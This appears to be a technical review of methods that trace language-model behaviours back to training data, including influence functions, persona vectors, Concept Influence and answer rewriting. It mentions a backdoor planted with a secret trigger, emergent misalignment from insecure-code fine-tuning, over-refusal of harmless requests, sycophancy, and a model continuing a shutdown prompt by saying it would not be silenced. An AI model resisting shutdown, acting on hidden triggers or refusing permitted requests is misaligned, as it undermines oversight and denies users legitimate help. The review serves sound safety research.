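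Training on random subsets partly solves this problem. If each model trains on 70% of the data, a model that lacks the first copy of the phone number still has the second 70% of the time. The average leak rate is therefore 70% without the first copy and 100% with it, which gives that copy a score of −30 percentage points instead of zero. But with ten copies, the score shrinks to about −0.002 points, because a random subset almost always includes at least one of the other nine. Smaller subsets miss more copies, and Hammoudeh and Lowd cite evidence that smaller subsets can sometimes be better than large ones at revealing examples planted by an attacker.

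STRIDE cannot represent the phone number case because it assumes that contributions add up, and two contributions of zero cannot add up to −1. Dagli et al. acknowledge that this assumption may fail for memorised content. Ordinary influence functions make the same assumption. They also have a second weakness here, since a model that has memorised a number has almost no loss left on it, so the gradients for both copies are close to zero. A sensible precaution is to group near-identical documents before scoring and remove each group as a unit, though this won't catch a fact that ten authors have each worded differently.

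### Redundancy and vanishing gradients in a controlled test

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so the documents that stated a fact were its only possible source. They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured recall. For a fact with 50 documents, for example, recall is the share of them ranked in the top 50.

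When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods did badly throughout. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well in every condition, partly because each function had a unique name.

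Yu and colleagues also offer the most concrete defence of gradient methods, because they found a cause that developers can fix. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of the standard loss is

∇(standard loss) = (1 − *p*) × ∇(negative log-odds)

where the log-odds are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the size of the other. The tokens that state a well-learned fact thus almost disappear from the score, and averaging over the whole document buries what is left. The proposed repair is to use log-odds gradients and count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

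In one test of the identity approximation, counting only the top ten tokens raised recall from 0.01 to 0.30, using log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all tasks, the combination added 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods it applied to.

To check the result on data it had not designed, the team took an existing benchmark of facts, removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. At the largest removal, factual accuracy fell by 40% rather than 8% when TRAK used log-odds, and by 46% rather than 30% when EK-FAC used both changes. Counting only the top tokens mattered much less here, changing the fall by at most six points in either direction. The log-odds correction therefore looks safer to adopt. Both changes remain untested on long answers, since every question in the invented-fact experiment had a one-token answer.

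### Shared words and indirect causes

Fine-tuning on invented facts differs greatly from pretraining, so Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, with and without the sentences that had a chosen property. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

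| Property | Example | Best share of relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

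K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts. The identity approximation was consistently the weakest. BM25 always found relevant sentences for the reflexive pronouns.

For facts, the top-ranked examples tended to share words with the fact. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten examples mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments, such as a city name followed by a date. The team had scaled all gradients to the same magnitude, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

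Shared words may also explain an example from Dagli's team. They prompted the model OLMo 2 7B with the start of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and it continued that it would not be silenced. STRIDE ranked legal advice to US federal contractors about a government shutdown as the most influential document. That advice recommends continuing work until an official order arrives, so a real connection is conceivable, but without a retraining test, the word "shutdown" is the likelier explanation.

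Text similarity can even produce convincing results when there is no effect to find. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of mathematics problems in a training set and searched for them with AirRep, a method based on learned text representations. It retrieved 89.8% of the copies for problems the model had memorised and 94.2% for problems it had not. Finding a copy therefore did not show whether it had affected the model.

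Dai's team provides the strongest evidence that influence functions pick up more than vocabulary. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus, set aside those that contained the pattern, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained five small models with different random starting points. For every pattern and every model, removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 44.

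Removing the same number of sentences chosen by BM25 did less damage. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but they contained parts of the relevant grammatical structure far more often. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered the score on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by only 0.3.

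This changes how to read the modest percentages in Sindlinger's experiment, which counts a sentence without the property as a miss. Dai and colleagues show that such sentences can matter a great deal as a group. Sindlinger's team found the same kind of indirect support in its own rankings. For example, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". And after the team removed every sentence it could find that linked the two names, the filtered models still answered more than half of the facts that the full models had learned. Either other sentences supported those answers or the models guessed well from general patterns, so there was no small set of sentences to find.

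The difference between the two studies comes partly from the patterns they chose and partly from what they compared. Dai's team measured the model's preference for a correct sentence over a nearly identical incorrect one, which cancels most of the effect of shared vocabulary. Sindlinger's main results also use such pairs, and without them the rankings were poor for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative. This supports the precaution of tracing the goblin sentence against the same sentence with "bug". Concept Influence, which traces a direction inside the model instead of a loss, is another way to address this problem.

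### Sensitivity to settings and disagreement between methods

After choosing a method, a developer must also decide which layers to use, since computing gradients for all of them takes a lot of computation. Earlier researchers recommended the first layer, which converts tokens into numbers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested this recommendation in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They added errors to the training data for eight language tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores and retrained the model, running each setting ten times. On Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers generally worked best, and the best layers beat the worst by 10–15% in test accuracy. Replacing the average across layers with a voting scheme improved two methods further and made a third worse. On Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers did better than removing examples at random.

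Curvature settings made little difference within one method in Sindlinger's tests. K-FAC and EK-FAC produced almost identical rankings, with correlations of at least 0.97, and a tenfold change in damping altered the share of relevant sentences by less than two points on average. An alternative that compresses the test gradients and processes them in batches gave rankings that correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75, although its top ten were at most six points less relevant. Equally relevant lists can still contain different sentences, which is a problem for someone deciding what to delete. The comparison used only 16 test pairs per grammatical pattern.

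Methods that rely on different kinds of information disagree much more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, general-purpose text embeddings and word overlap. The study tested whether one method's scores for a pair of training documents predict which of the two another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with text embeddings.

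Schoenegger and Roth found that plain gradients and Hessian-adjusted gradients predict each other's pairwise choices well, even though their full rankings hardly correlate. They suggest that such methods can replace one another in some uses. This probably doesn't extend to deleting harmful data, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and that weight can be negative. A method that ranked every document in exactly the reverse order would therefore get a perfect score.

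Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is right, so researchers also compare their predictions with the results of actual retraining. The usual measure is the linear datamodelling score, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of training on random subsets. In the pretraining tests by Dagli's team, STRIDE scored only 0.17 on a model with 1.38 billion parameters and the gradient method LoGRA 0.11, where 1 would be perfect. Berdoz and colleagues instead trained the model for one more step on each method's top-ranked example and measured the change in the probability of the model's output. On Wikipedia text, the change was 4% for TrackStar, 2% for a random example, 134% for their own method and 159% for BM25. This test favours methods that find examples with a strong immediate effect, which may not be the ones that mattered in the original training. The team also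 checked its method by full retraining and got good results, but it tested only four outputs.

Combining methods from different families can help if they make different mistakes. When Dagli's team searched for the planted mathematics problems, LoGRA found the copies for 62% of them, and adding the examples STRIDE flagged raised this to 74%. A random selection would have found about 1%, so the longer list alone does not explain the gain.

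## Following the effect through the model's internal features

Developers can keep shared vocabulary from dominating the rankings by measuring something inside the model. If a direction in the activations corresponds to flattery, they can estimate which examples strengthen that direction, whatever words a flattering answer uses. The strength of a direction also has a gradient, unlike a judge's verdict on an answer.

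### Finding a direction to trace

A persona vector is a probe for a character trait, such as malice or flattery. To build one, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, researchers write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that brings out its opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit the prompt. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtract:

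*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The inner product of *v* with the activations for a new piece of text measures how strongly the trait is present. To check that the direction affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes (called steering) and see whether the trait gets stronger.

In Olmo 3, persona vectors can be extracted after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steer the finished chat model, so it is reasonable to examine fine-tuning data with a direction taken from the model before fine-tuning. But the earliest vectors steered the model even though their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3 (1 would mean an identical direction), so a successful steering test doesn't show that researchers have found exactly the right direction.

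A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the model's activations without needing a list of traits in advance. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from thousands of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers label the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

### Concept Influence and its two shortcuts

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a direction with the influence function, *I*(*z*) ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*B*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*), which works for any measurement *B* that has a gradient. Let *a* be the activations at the chosen layer for a test text, and let *B* = *v*ᵀ*a*. Since *v* is fixed, only the activations depend on the weights, and the chain rule gives

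∇*B* = *J*(test)ᵀ *v*

*J* is the Jacobian, a table of how much each activation would change if each weight rose slightly. Concept Influence is therefore

*I*(*z*) ≈ (1/*n*) × [*J*(test)ᵀ *v*]ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A negative value means that removing *z* would weaken the concept on the test text.

This takes as long as tracing an output, so Kowal and colleagues derive two faster methods by discarding parts of the formula. They first replace *H* with the identity matrix, which discards the curvature. The part of the training gradient that matters here also passes through the chosen layer, so it equals *J*(train)ᵀ*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Leaving out the constant 1/*n*, the score becomes

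*v*ᵀ *J*(test) *J*(train)ᵀ *g*

The product of the two Jacobians describes how much the test text and the training example rely on the same weights. Replacing this product with the identity as well leaves *v*ᵀ*g*, which no longer depends on the test text.

Finally, they replace the gradient with a difference between two sets of activations, those for the training answer *y* and those for the answer *y*′ that the model would have given by itself:

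projection difference = *v*ᵀ[*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

Here *x* is the training prompt. This last replacement is a plausible approximation and does not follow strictly from the formula. It also reverses the sign, so a high score now marks an example that should strengthen the concept.

The vector filter goes one step further and drops the model's own answer:

vector filter = *v*ᵀ*a*(*x*, *y*)

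The vector filter can't distinguish training answers that would change the model's behavior from those that match what it already does. Suppose one training answer scores 5 for flattery and the model's own answer would score 4.8, while another scores 3 and the model's own would score 0. The filter ranks the first training answer higher, although the second should teach the model more flattery. Projection difference subtracts the score of the model's own answer, giving 0.2 for the first and 3 for the second.

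Projection difference comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. Kowal and colleagues report that Chen's team used persona vectors to identify fine-tuning data that would make a model show a given trait. Neither shortcut requires the fine-tuned model, so developers can screen data before training on it.

| Method | What it discards | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
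| Influence function on an output | Curvature detail lost by EK-FAC | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Curvature detail lost by EK-FAC | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | All curvature, shared weights and the test text | 142 |
| Vector filter | The same, plus the model's own answer | 57 |

The first two times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the shortcuts save even more time than the table suggests.

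### Testing the rankings by retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets of opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half the answers in each dataset were benign and half were bad, such as insecure code or incorrect sums. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model and had a judge rate it for "evil" and sycophancy.

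Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training only on the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With the insecure code, the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1%, while the selected examples produced a score about ten times as high.

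The shortcuts did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. They were much less reliable for mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like malice, and the vector filter sometimes failed entirely on them. This is a serious limitation for tracing side effects. But the full method was not always best either. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice, possibly because the model was already somewhat sycophantic and the subtraction removed what it would have said anyway.

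The comparison slightly favours the gradient methods, which used answers from the fine-tuned model as test text. The datasets are also easier than most real ones, since half their examples are bad. Kowal and colleagues therefore fine-tuned another model, Qwen2-7B, on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. Training on everything raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and a score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but raised the evil score to only 0.8. A random 5% would be a useful comparison, because the evil score also tends to be lower with less data.

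They also used a sparse autoencoder to sort the influential examples by content. The test text was an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function picked out groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence picked out groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The autoencoder came from a different model, Gemma, so these groups describe the training text and may not match Qwen's features.

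All of this requires a developer to choose a concept first. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues instead searched for features that had appeared during fine-tuning. They trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger, then compared feature dictionaries from before and after. When they traced the new features back to the data, recall for the planted examples among the top ten was 0.96, although they gave the method no information about the trigger. It is not yet known whether this works for a large model, where fine-tuning changes many things at once.

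### Tracing the origin of one component

Concept Influence changes the measurement but still lets all the weights that affect it vary. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, also restrict the calculation to the weights of one component, or unit. With "unit" marking gradients and curvature for those weights alone, and *f* for a test of what the unit does, the influence of removing an example is

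*I*(*z*) ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f*(unit)ᵀ *H*(unit)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, unit)

They studied induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", an induction head makes "B" more likely. For each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, they took the training data from the period in which these heads form and scored each example's influence on the heads. They then repeated that period without the most influential examples, removing up to 10% of the data. The heads formed later or more weakly, while removing the same number of random examples made almost no difference. Duplicating the influential examples made the heads form sooner.

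The influential examples included XML code, text in the mathematical notation LaTeX, and strings of repeated nonsense. A developer looking for the source of a useful skill would be unlikely to suspect the nonsense, and might well delete it as noise.

But the heads still formed, and they eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples. They continued to develop even when the model was not trained on 95% of the examples in part of that period. Repetition is so common in text that there is always more data to learn it from. An unwanted habit that many documents support could return in the same way, so developers should measure it again at the end of training, not just shortly after the deletion.

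Restricting the influence calculation to one unit also misses indirect causes. An induction head relies on an earlier head that tracks the previous token. A training example could help the induction head by improving that earlier head, but the calculation leaves out the earlier head's weights. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path but found that this mixes direct and indirect effects. They also applied the method to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but they only inspected the top-ranked text and did not retrain the models.

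### Tracing a rule made of several features

A behaviour such as refusing a request rarely depends on one known component. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore trace a rule that combines several features. They took 75 features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all of which responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a weighted sum of these features to the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". With the feature activations in a table *X* and the log-probabilities in a list *Y*, the weights of the rule are

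*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and λ keeps the weights from growing too large. They simulated a single training step on each of 200 examples and estimated how it would change *W*. An example can change the rule by altering how active the features are (*X*) or how readily the model refuses (*Y*), and the method separates these two contributions.

In one training example, the assistant refuses to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, the example strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes. It also strengthened the link for a feature that detects descriptions of religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link for a feature about copyright permission. Habibi and colleagues use the term cross-feature interference for this effect, in which one example changes the weights of several features. This is different from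 an interaction between features, which their rule can't represent because it adds up the features' contributions and has no terms for pairs of features.

The rule also approximates the model poorly. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it predicted refusals with 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it reached 70%, but always giving the more common answer would have scored 68%. In one version, the largest positive weight belonged to a feature that was actually more active when the model complied, which Habibi and colleagues attribute to the fitting method. A change in such a weight may reveal little about the model.

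They nevertheless used the method to find examples whose main effect fell on the wrong features. After fine-tuning on all 200 examples, the model responded appropriately to 79.5% of test prompts, down from 85% before fine-tuning, because it now refused too many harmless requests. Removing examples by an automatic criterion gave 80%, and removing only those that a human reviewer also judged mistaken gave 84%. The gain of 4.5 percentage points is nine answers out of 200, from a single training run, and there was no comparison with removing examples at random. The method might be useful for choosing which examples a person should review, but the evidence for anything beyond that is weak.

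### Features of the prompt that trigger the wrong behaviour

Tracing can also start from features of the text. When someone asks Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answers that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such mistakes to how developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The model may learn to recognise a chunk by an incidental feature of its prompts, and then show the chunk's behaviour wherever that feature appears.

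Their tool TURF searches for such features. A language model first lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every training answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". TURF sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. Given a faulty answer, it then works as follows:

1. A language model describes the answer without seeing the rule it broke, and a second one picks the attributes most responsible for the fault.
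2. TURF retrieves the 1,000 answer attributes in the training data that are most similar to each of these.
3. It counts how often each group of prompt attributes occurs in the examples they came from.
4. The attribute of the faulty prompt whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Murray and colleagues applied TURF and simpler searches to Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that Ai2 fine-tuned on data it has published in full.

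| Feature of the prompt | Unwanted response | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate words such as "elucidate" | Code that nobody requested | About 2,000 uses of the word, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| A question about who made an AI model | Claims that Ai2 made other companies' models | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity |
| LaTeX notation | Invented results from a software tool the model doesn't have | A mathematics dataset with LaTeX in 23% of prompts and the tool in 65% of answers |
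| Labels such as "Context:" | Very short answers without reasoning | Exercises in extracting data from text |
| "iPhone 13" | Refusal | Several refusals to give technical details of the phone |

TURF finds correlations and does not estimate influence, so separate tests are needed to check whether the features cause the faults. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the imaginary tool 50% more often and its accuracy fell. Adding the data-extraction style to logic questions made Tülu 3's answers 70% shorter and reduced its accuracy by 14%, while a different model, Qwen2, hardly changed. These tests show that the features trigger the faults in Tülu 3, but only retraining can show that particular training examples created the triggers.

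They did retrain for one fault. When a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 denies that he invented it. Its training data include coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to contradict mistaken users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Training on fewer of these 250 made the model deny fewer true inventions, and so did adding questions with true premises and proper answers. In every case the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Adding questions is attractive because it deletes no training data and gives the model examples of when not to contradict the user.

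Murray and colleagues then varied the number of invention examples with and without the rest of coconot. Without those other examples, the model denied true inventions less often, so the invention examples were only part of the cause. Coconot's other prompts had apparently made the model more argumentative in general, and the invention examples linked that tendency to a particular form of question.

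A lower rate without coconot isn't enough to show the interaction between datasets that they describe, because the rate would also fall if the two effects simply added up. In an interaction, the invention examples have a larger (or smaller) effect when the rest of coconot is present. Suppose the model denies 50% of true inventions after training on both sets, 20% with only the invention examples, 10% with only the rest of coconot and 2% with neither. The contrast between the two effects is then (50 − 10) − (20 − 2) = 22 percentage points. If the first figure were 28%, the contrast would be zero, but removing the rest of coconot would still lower the rate from 28% to 20%.

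### Tracing an interaction between features

Methods that trace one output or one feature can miss the data responsible for a combination. In the earlier customer-service example, harm was common only when a prompt both asked about medicines and requested a one-line answer. The influence function can be adapted to this case, though the adaptation below is derived from the formula and is not a published result.

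Let *B*(AB), *B*(A), *B*(B) and *B*(0) be the average harm on prompts with both features, only the first, only the second and neither. The target is *C*, the interaction contrast of these four measurements. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇*C* = ∇*B*(AB) − ∇*B*(A) − ∇*B*(B) + ∇*B*(0)

The rest of the formula, (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*), is the same for all four measurements. Substituting ∇*C* for ∇*B* therefore gives

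*I*(*z*, *C*) = *I*(*z*, AB) − *I*(*z*, A) − *I*(*z*, B) + *I*(*z*, 0)

Developers would combine the four gradients first and score the training data once, so this takes hardly longer than tracing a single output. The four sets of prompts should differ only in the two features. Each *B* could be the probability that the model would choose a fixed harmful answer over a fixed safe one. It could also be the activation along an internal direction, and developers could then see which examples make a concept unusually active when both features are present.

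Suppose one group of training examples contains curt answers about medicines and another contains careless advice on many subjects. The table gives invented estimates, in percentage points, of how removing each group would change the rate of harm.

| Prompts | Without the curt medical answers | Without the careless advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, one-line answer | −8 | −5 |
| Medicines only | 0 | −3 |
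| One-line answer only | 0 | −3 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −2 | −3 |
| Interaction contrast | −8 | 0 |

Ranking by average harm puts the careless advice first, while ranking by the contrast picks out the curt medical answers, which affect only the combination. Developers should look at both, because an example can also reduce the contrast by making harm more common on prompts with a single feature. The contrast is also less precise, with twice the error of any one of the four estimates if their errors are independent and similar in size.

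This method traces an interaction between features of the prompt, but it can't reveal an interaction between training examples, such as the one suspected in coconot, because the influence function adds up the effects of the removed examples. Finding such an interaction takes four training runs: one with both sets of examples, two with each set alone, and one with neither.

### When a feature misleads

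A probe may track something that only correlates with the concept. If the dishonest answers used to build it were also shorter than the honest ones, *v* will partly measure brevity, and Concept Influence will flag training examples with short answers. Retraining without the flagged examples can reveal the error if the team then checks the model's answers for dishonesty. A team that checked only the probe would see the score fall and think it had fixed the dishonesty.

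A feature dictionary may also divide the model's activity in an unhelpful way. One feature in Habibi's study responded to both requests for conspiracy theories and tasks about email subject lines, so an example that strengthened it could have been about either. One concept may instead be split among several features, in which case tracing only one of them misses the data behind the others. A dictionary built before fine-tuning, like Habibi's, can't show features that fine-tuning creates.

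Even a clean, accurately labelled feature may not cause the behaviour, so developers can test it by suppressing it and checking whether the answers change. Steering gives weaker evidence, because pushing the model towards flattery may produce flattery through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses.

These errors are easy to miss because the results look reasonable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. A natural control is to repeat the whole analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the analysis still produces a sensible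 list of training examples, the list reflects the method more than what the model learned.

### Are neurons better targets?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that much of this machinery may be unnecessary because a model's individual neurons are already mostly understandable. Many researchers had stopped studying individual neurons because one neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes much of this confusion to design flaws in early image models and to weak tools, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

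The most detailed evidence comes from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role. A judge model given a short description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but this task was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text.

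A neuron can seem to have unrelated roles when judged by the inputs that make it fire, yet contribute the same thing each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that adds the name John for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

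Neurons are more practical than sparse autoencoder features for tracing data. They need no second network, and each has its own weights, so Mechanistic Data Attribution applies to them directly. But they may be just as numerous and tangled as other features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

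A large change on rare prompts, where many side effects occur, could also raise average loss only slightly. Understanding each neuron is not enough to identify the set responsible for a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons have some connection to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A developer who can name the harm and collect examples therefore has good reason to start with a trained classifier. Neurons look more useful when the harm is unknown, because comparing them before and after fine-tuning can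 suggest what to trace.

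## Changing the training data and testing the change by retraining

Once developers have a list of suspect training examples, they can change those examples and retrain the model. Deleting an example is not always the best change, because it may also remove useful data, such as a good question paired with a bad answer or a real applicant's loan record with the wrong label. The table compares six options.

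| Change | Fault it suits | Main cost besides retraining | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove examples | A few planted or worthless examples | Very little | Anything useful in the same examples |
| Relabel them | Sound content with a wrong label, or a preference pair the wrong way round | Checking that the label really is wrong | Correct labels that were misjudged |
| Rewrite them | A good prompt with a bad answer | Writing and checking new answers | Detail and variety in the old answers |
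| Reweight them | Valid examples that are too rare or too common | Finding suitable weights | Accuracy on whatever now counts for less |
| Drop a whole source | Faults throughout one supplier's data | Replacing the data | All of the source's good examples |
| Add counterexamples | A habit that is right in some contexts and wrong in others | Collecting or writing new examples | Some of the intended habit, if there are too many |

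Removing bad training examples works well when there are few of them and they teach the model little else that is useful. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among about 41,600 ordinary ones. Tracing a long harmful answer back to training examples worked badly because most of the answer's words were harmless. The researchers instead had people confirm a few unsafe training examples, then searched for others with similar gradients. Models retrained without the examples found this way were safer.

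Developers can also remove part of an example. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, removed individual tokens from training. This worked better for a planted habit of mentioning goblins, which depends on particular words, than for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. They also tried separately to stop a model from learning individual formatting habits, such as bold type. Many of their methods also reduced emojis, tables and dashes, because texts with one kind of decoration tend to have the others. A filter for rude answers could similarly remove blunt, accurate ones.

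### Finding out what is wrong with an example

A single influence score may show that a record makes the model worse without showing what is wrong with it. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DeMix*, therefore keep a separate score for each example in a validation set. With *M* validation examples, the influence vector of training example *i* is

Φ(*i*) = [φ(*i*, 1), φ(*i*, 2), …, φ(*i*, *M*)]

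where φ(*i*, *j*) estimates the effect of training example *i* on the loss for validation example *j*. The pattern of these effects differs between three kinds of fault, which Deng and colleagues illustrate with census records and a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000:

- **Label error:** the record gives the wrong income bracket. It harms predictions for similar people whose brackets are correct and hardly affects anyone else.
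- **Feature error:** another entry is wrong, such as a sex that contradicts the person's role in the family. Most of the effects are close to zero, with small ups and downs for people near the boundary between the brackets.
- **Spurious correlation:** most high earners in the data come from country A and most low earners from country B, so the model judges income by country. DeMix flags the rare records that break this pattern, which strongly affect predictions for other people like them.

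In the third case, the flagged records are correct and deleting them would strengthen the false pattern, so DeMix gives them more weight. It replaces wrong labels with the model's best prediction and implausible entries with averages. It recognises the faults using a classifier that Deng and colleagues trained on data they had deliberately corrupted.

Corrupting half of the census data lowered the income model's accuracy from 85.8% to 75.3%. Discarding records by their overall influence score raised it to 79.3%. Discarding the records that DeMix flagged raised it to 82.9%, and repairing them raised it to 84.9%. But repair requires a correct diagnosis. A simpler method, which inferred the faults by grouping similar vectors, did worse than plain deletion on seven of the 11 tasks.

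The evidence for language models is much weaker. On two sets of preference pairs, repair raised a small model's win rate against GPT-4 by about two percentage points, but the standard deviation between training runs was roughly three or four. On one set, discarding the flagged pairs worked just as well. Deng and colleagues blame inaccurate influence estimates in large models. For now, a language model developer would probably learn more by reading a sample of the top-ranked examples.

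### Rewriting the answers

One fine-tuning prompt asks a model whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know". The original answer is a bluff about their shared atmosphere. Replacing that answer could teach the model to admit ignorance, whereas deleting the example would remove a good question along with the bad answer.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer), then selected the top or bottom 2.5%. In different runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with abstentions or attempted answers. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order. For comparison, they made the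 same changes to randomly chosen examples.

Deleting training examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction. Rewriting them moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

The model can learn something from the new answers that it couldn't learn from the old ones, so their success shows that the ranking found good examples to rewrite, but not that it found the original cause of the behaviour. Influence functions predict the effect of changing an example's weight, and here that prediction largely failed. Another result supports this reading. Luo and colleagues also chose examples by how strongly they activated an internal direction for unanswerable questions, but rewriting those answers to abstain added little, probably because many were already abstentions.

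Rewriting is also easy to overdo. When Luo and colleagues used it to strengthen OLMo 2 7B's refusal of harmful requests, the model's score on one set of harmful prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25 because the model refused many of them.

### Harmful requests with formatting instructions

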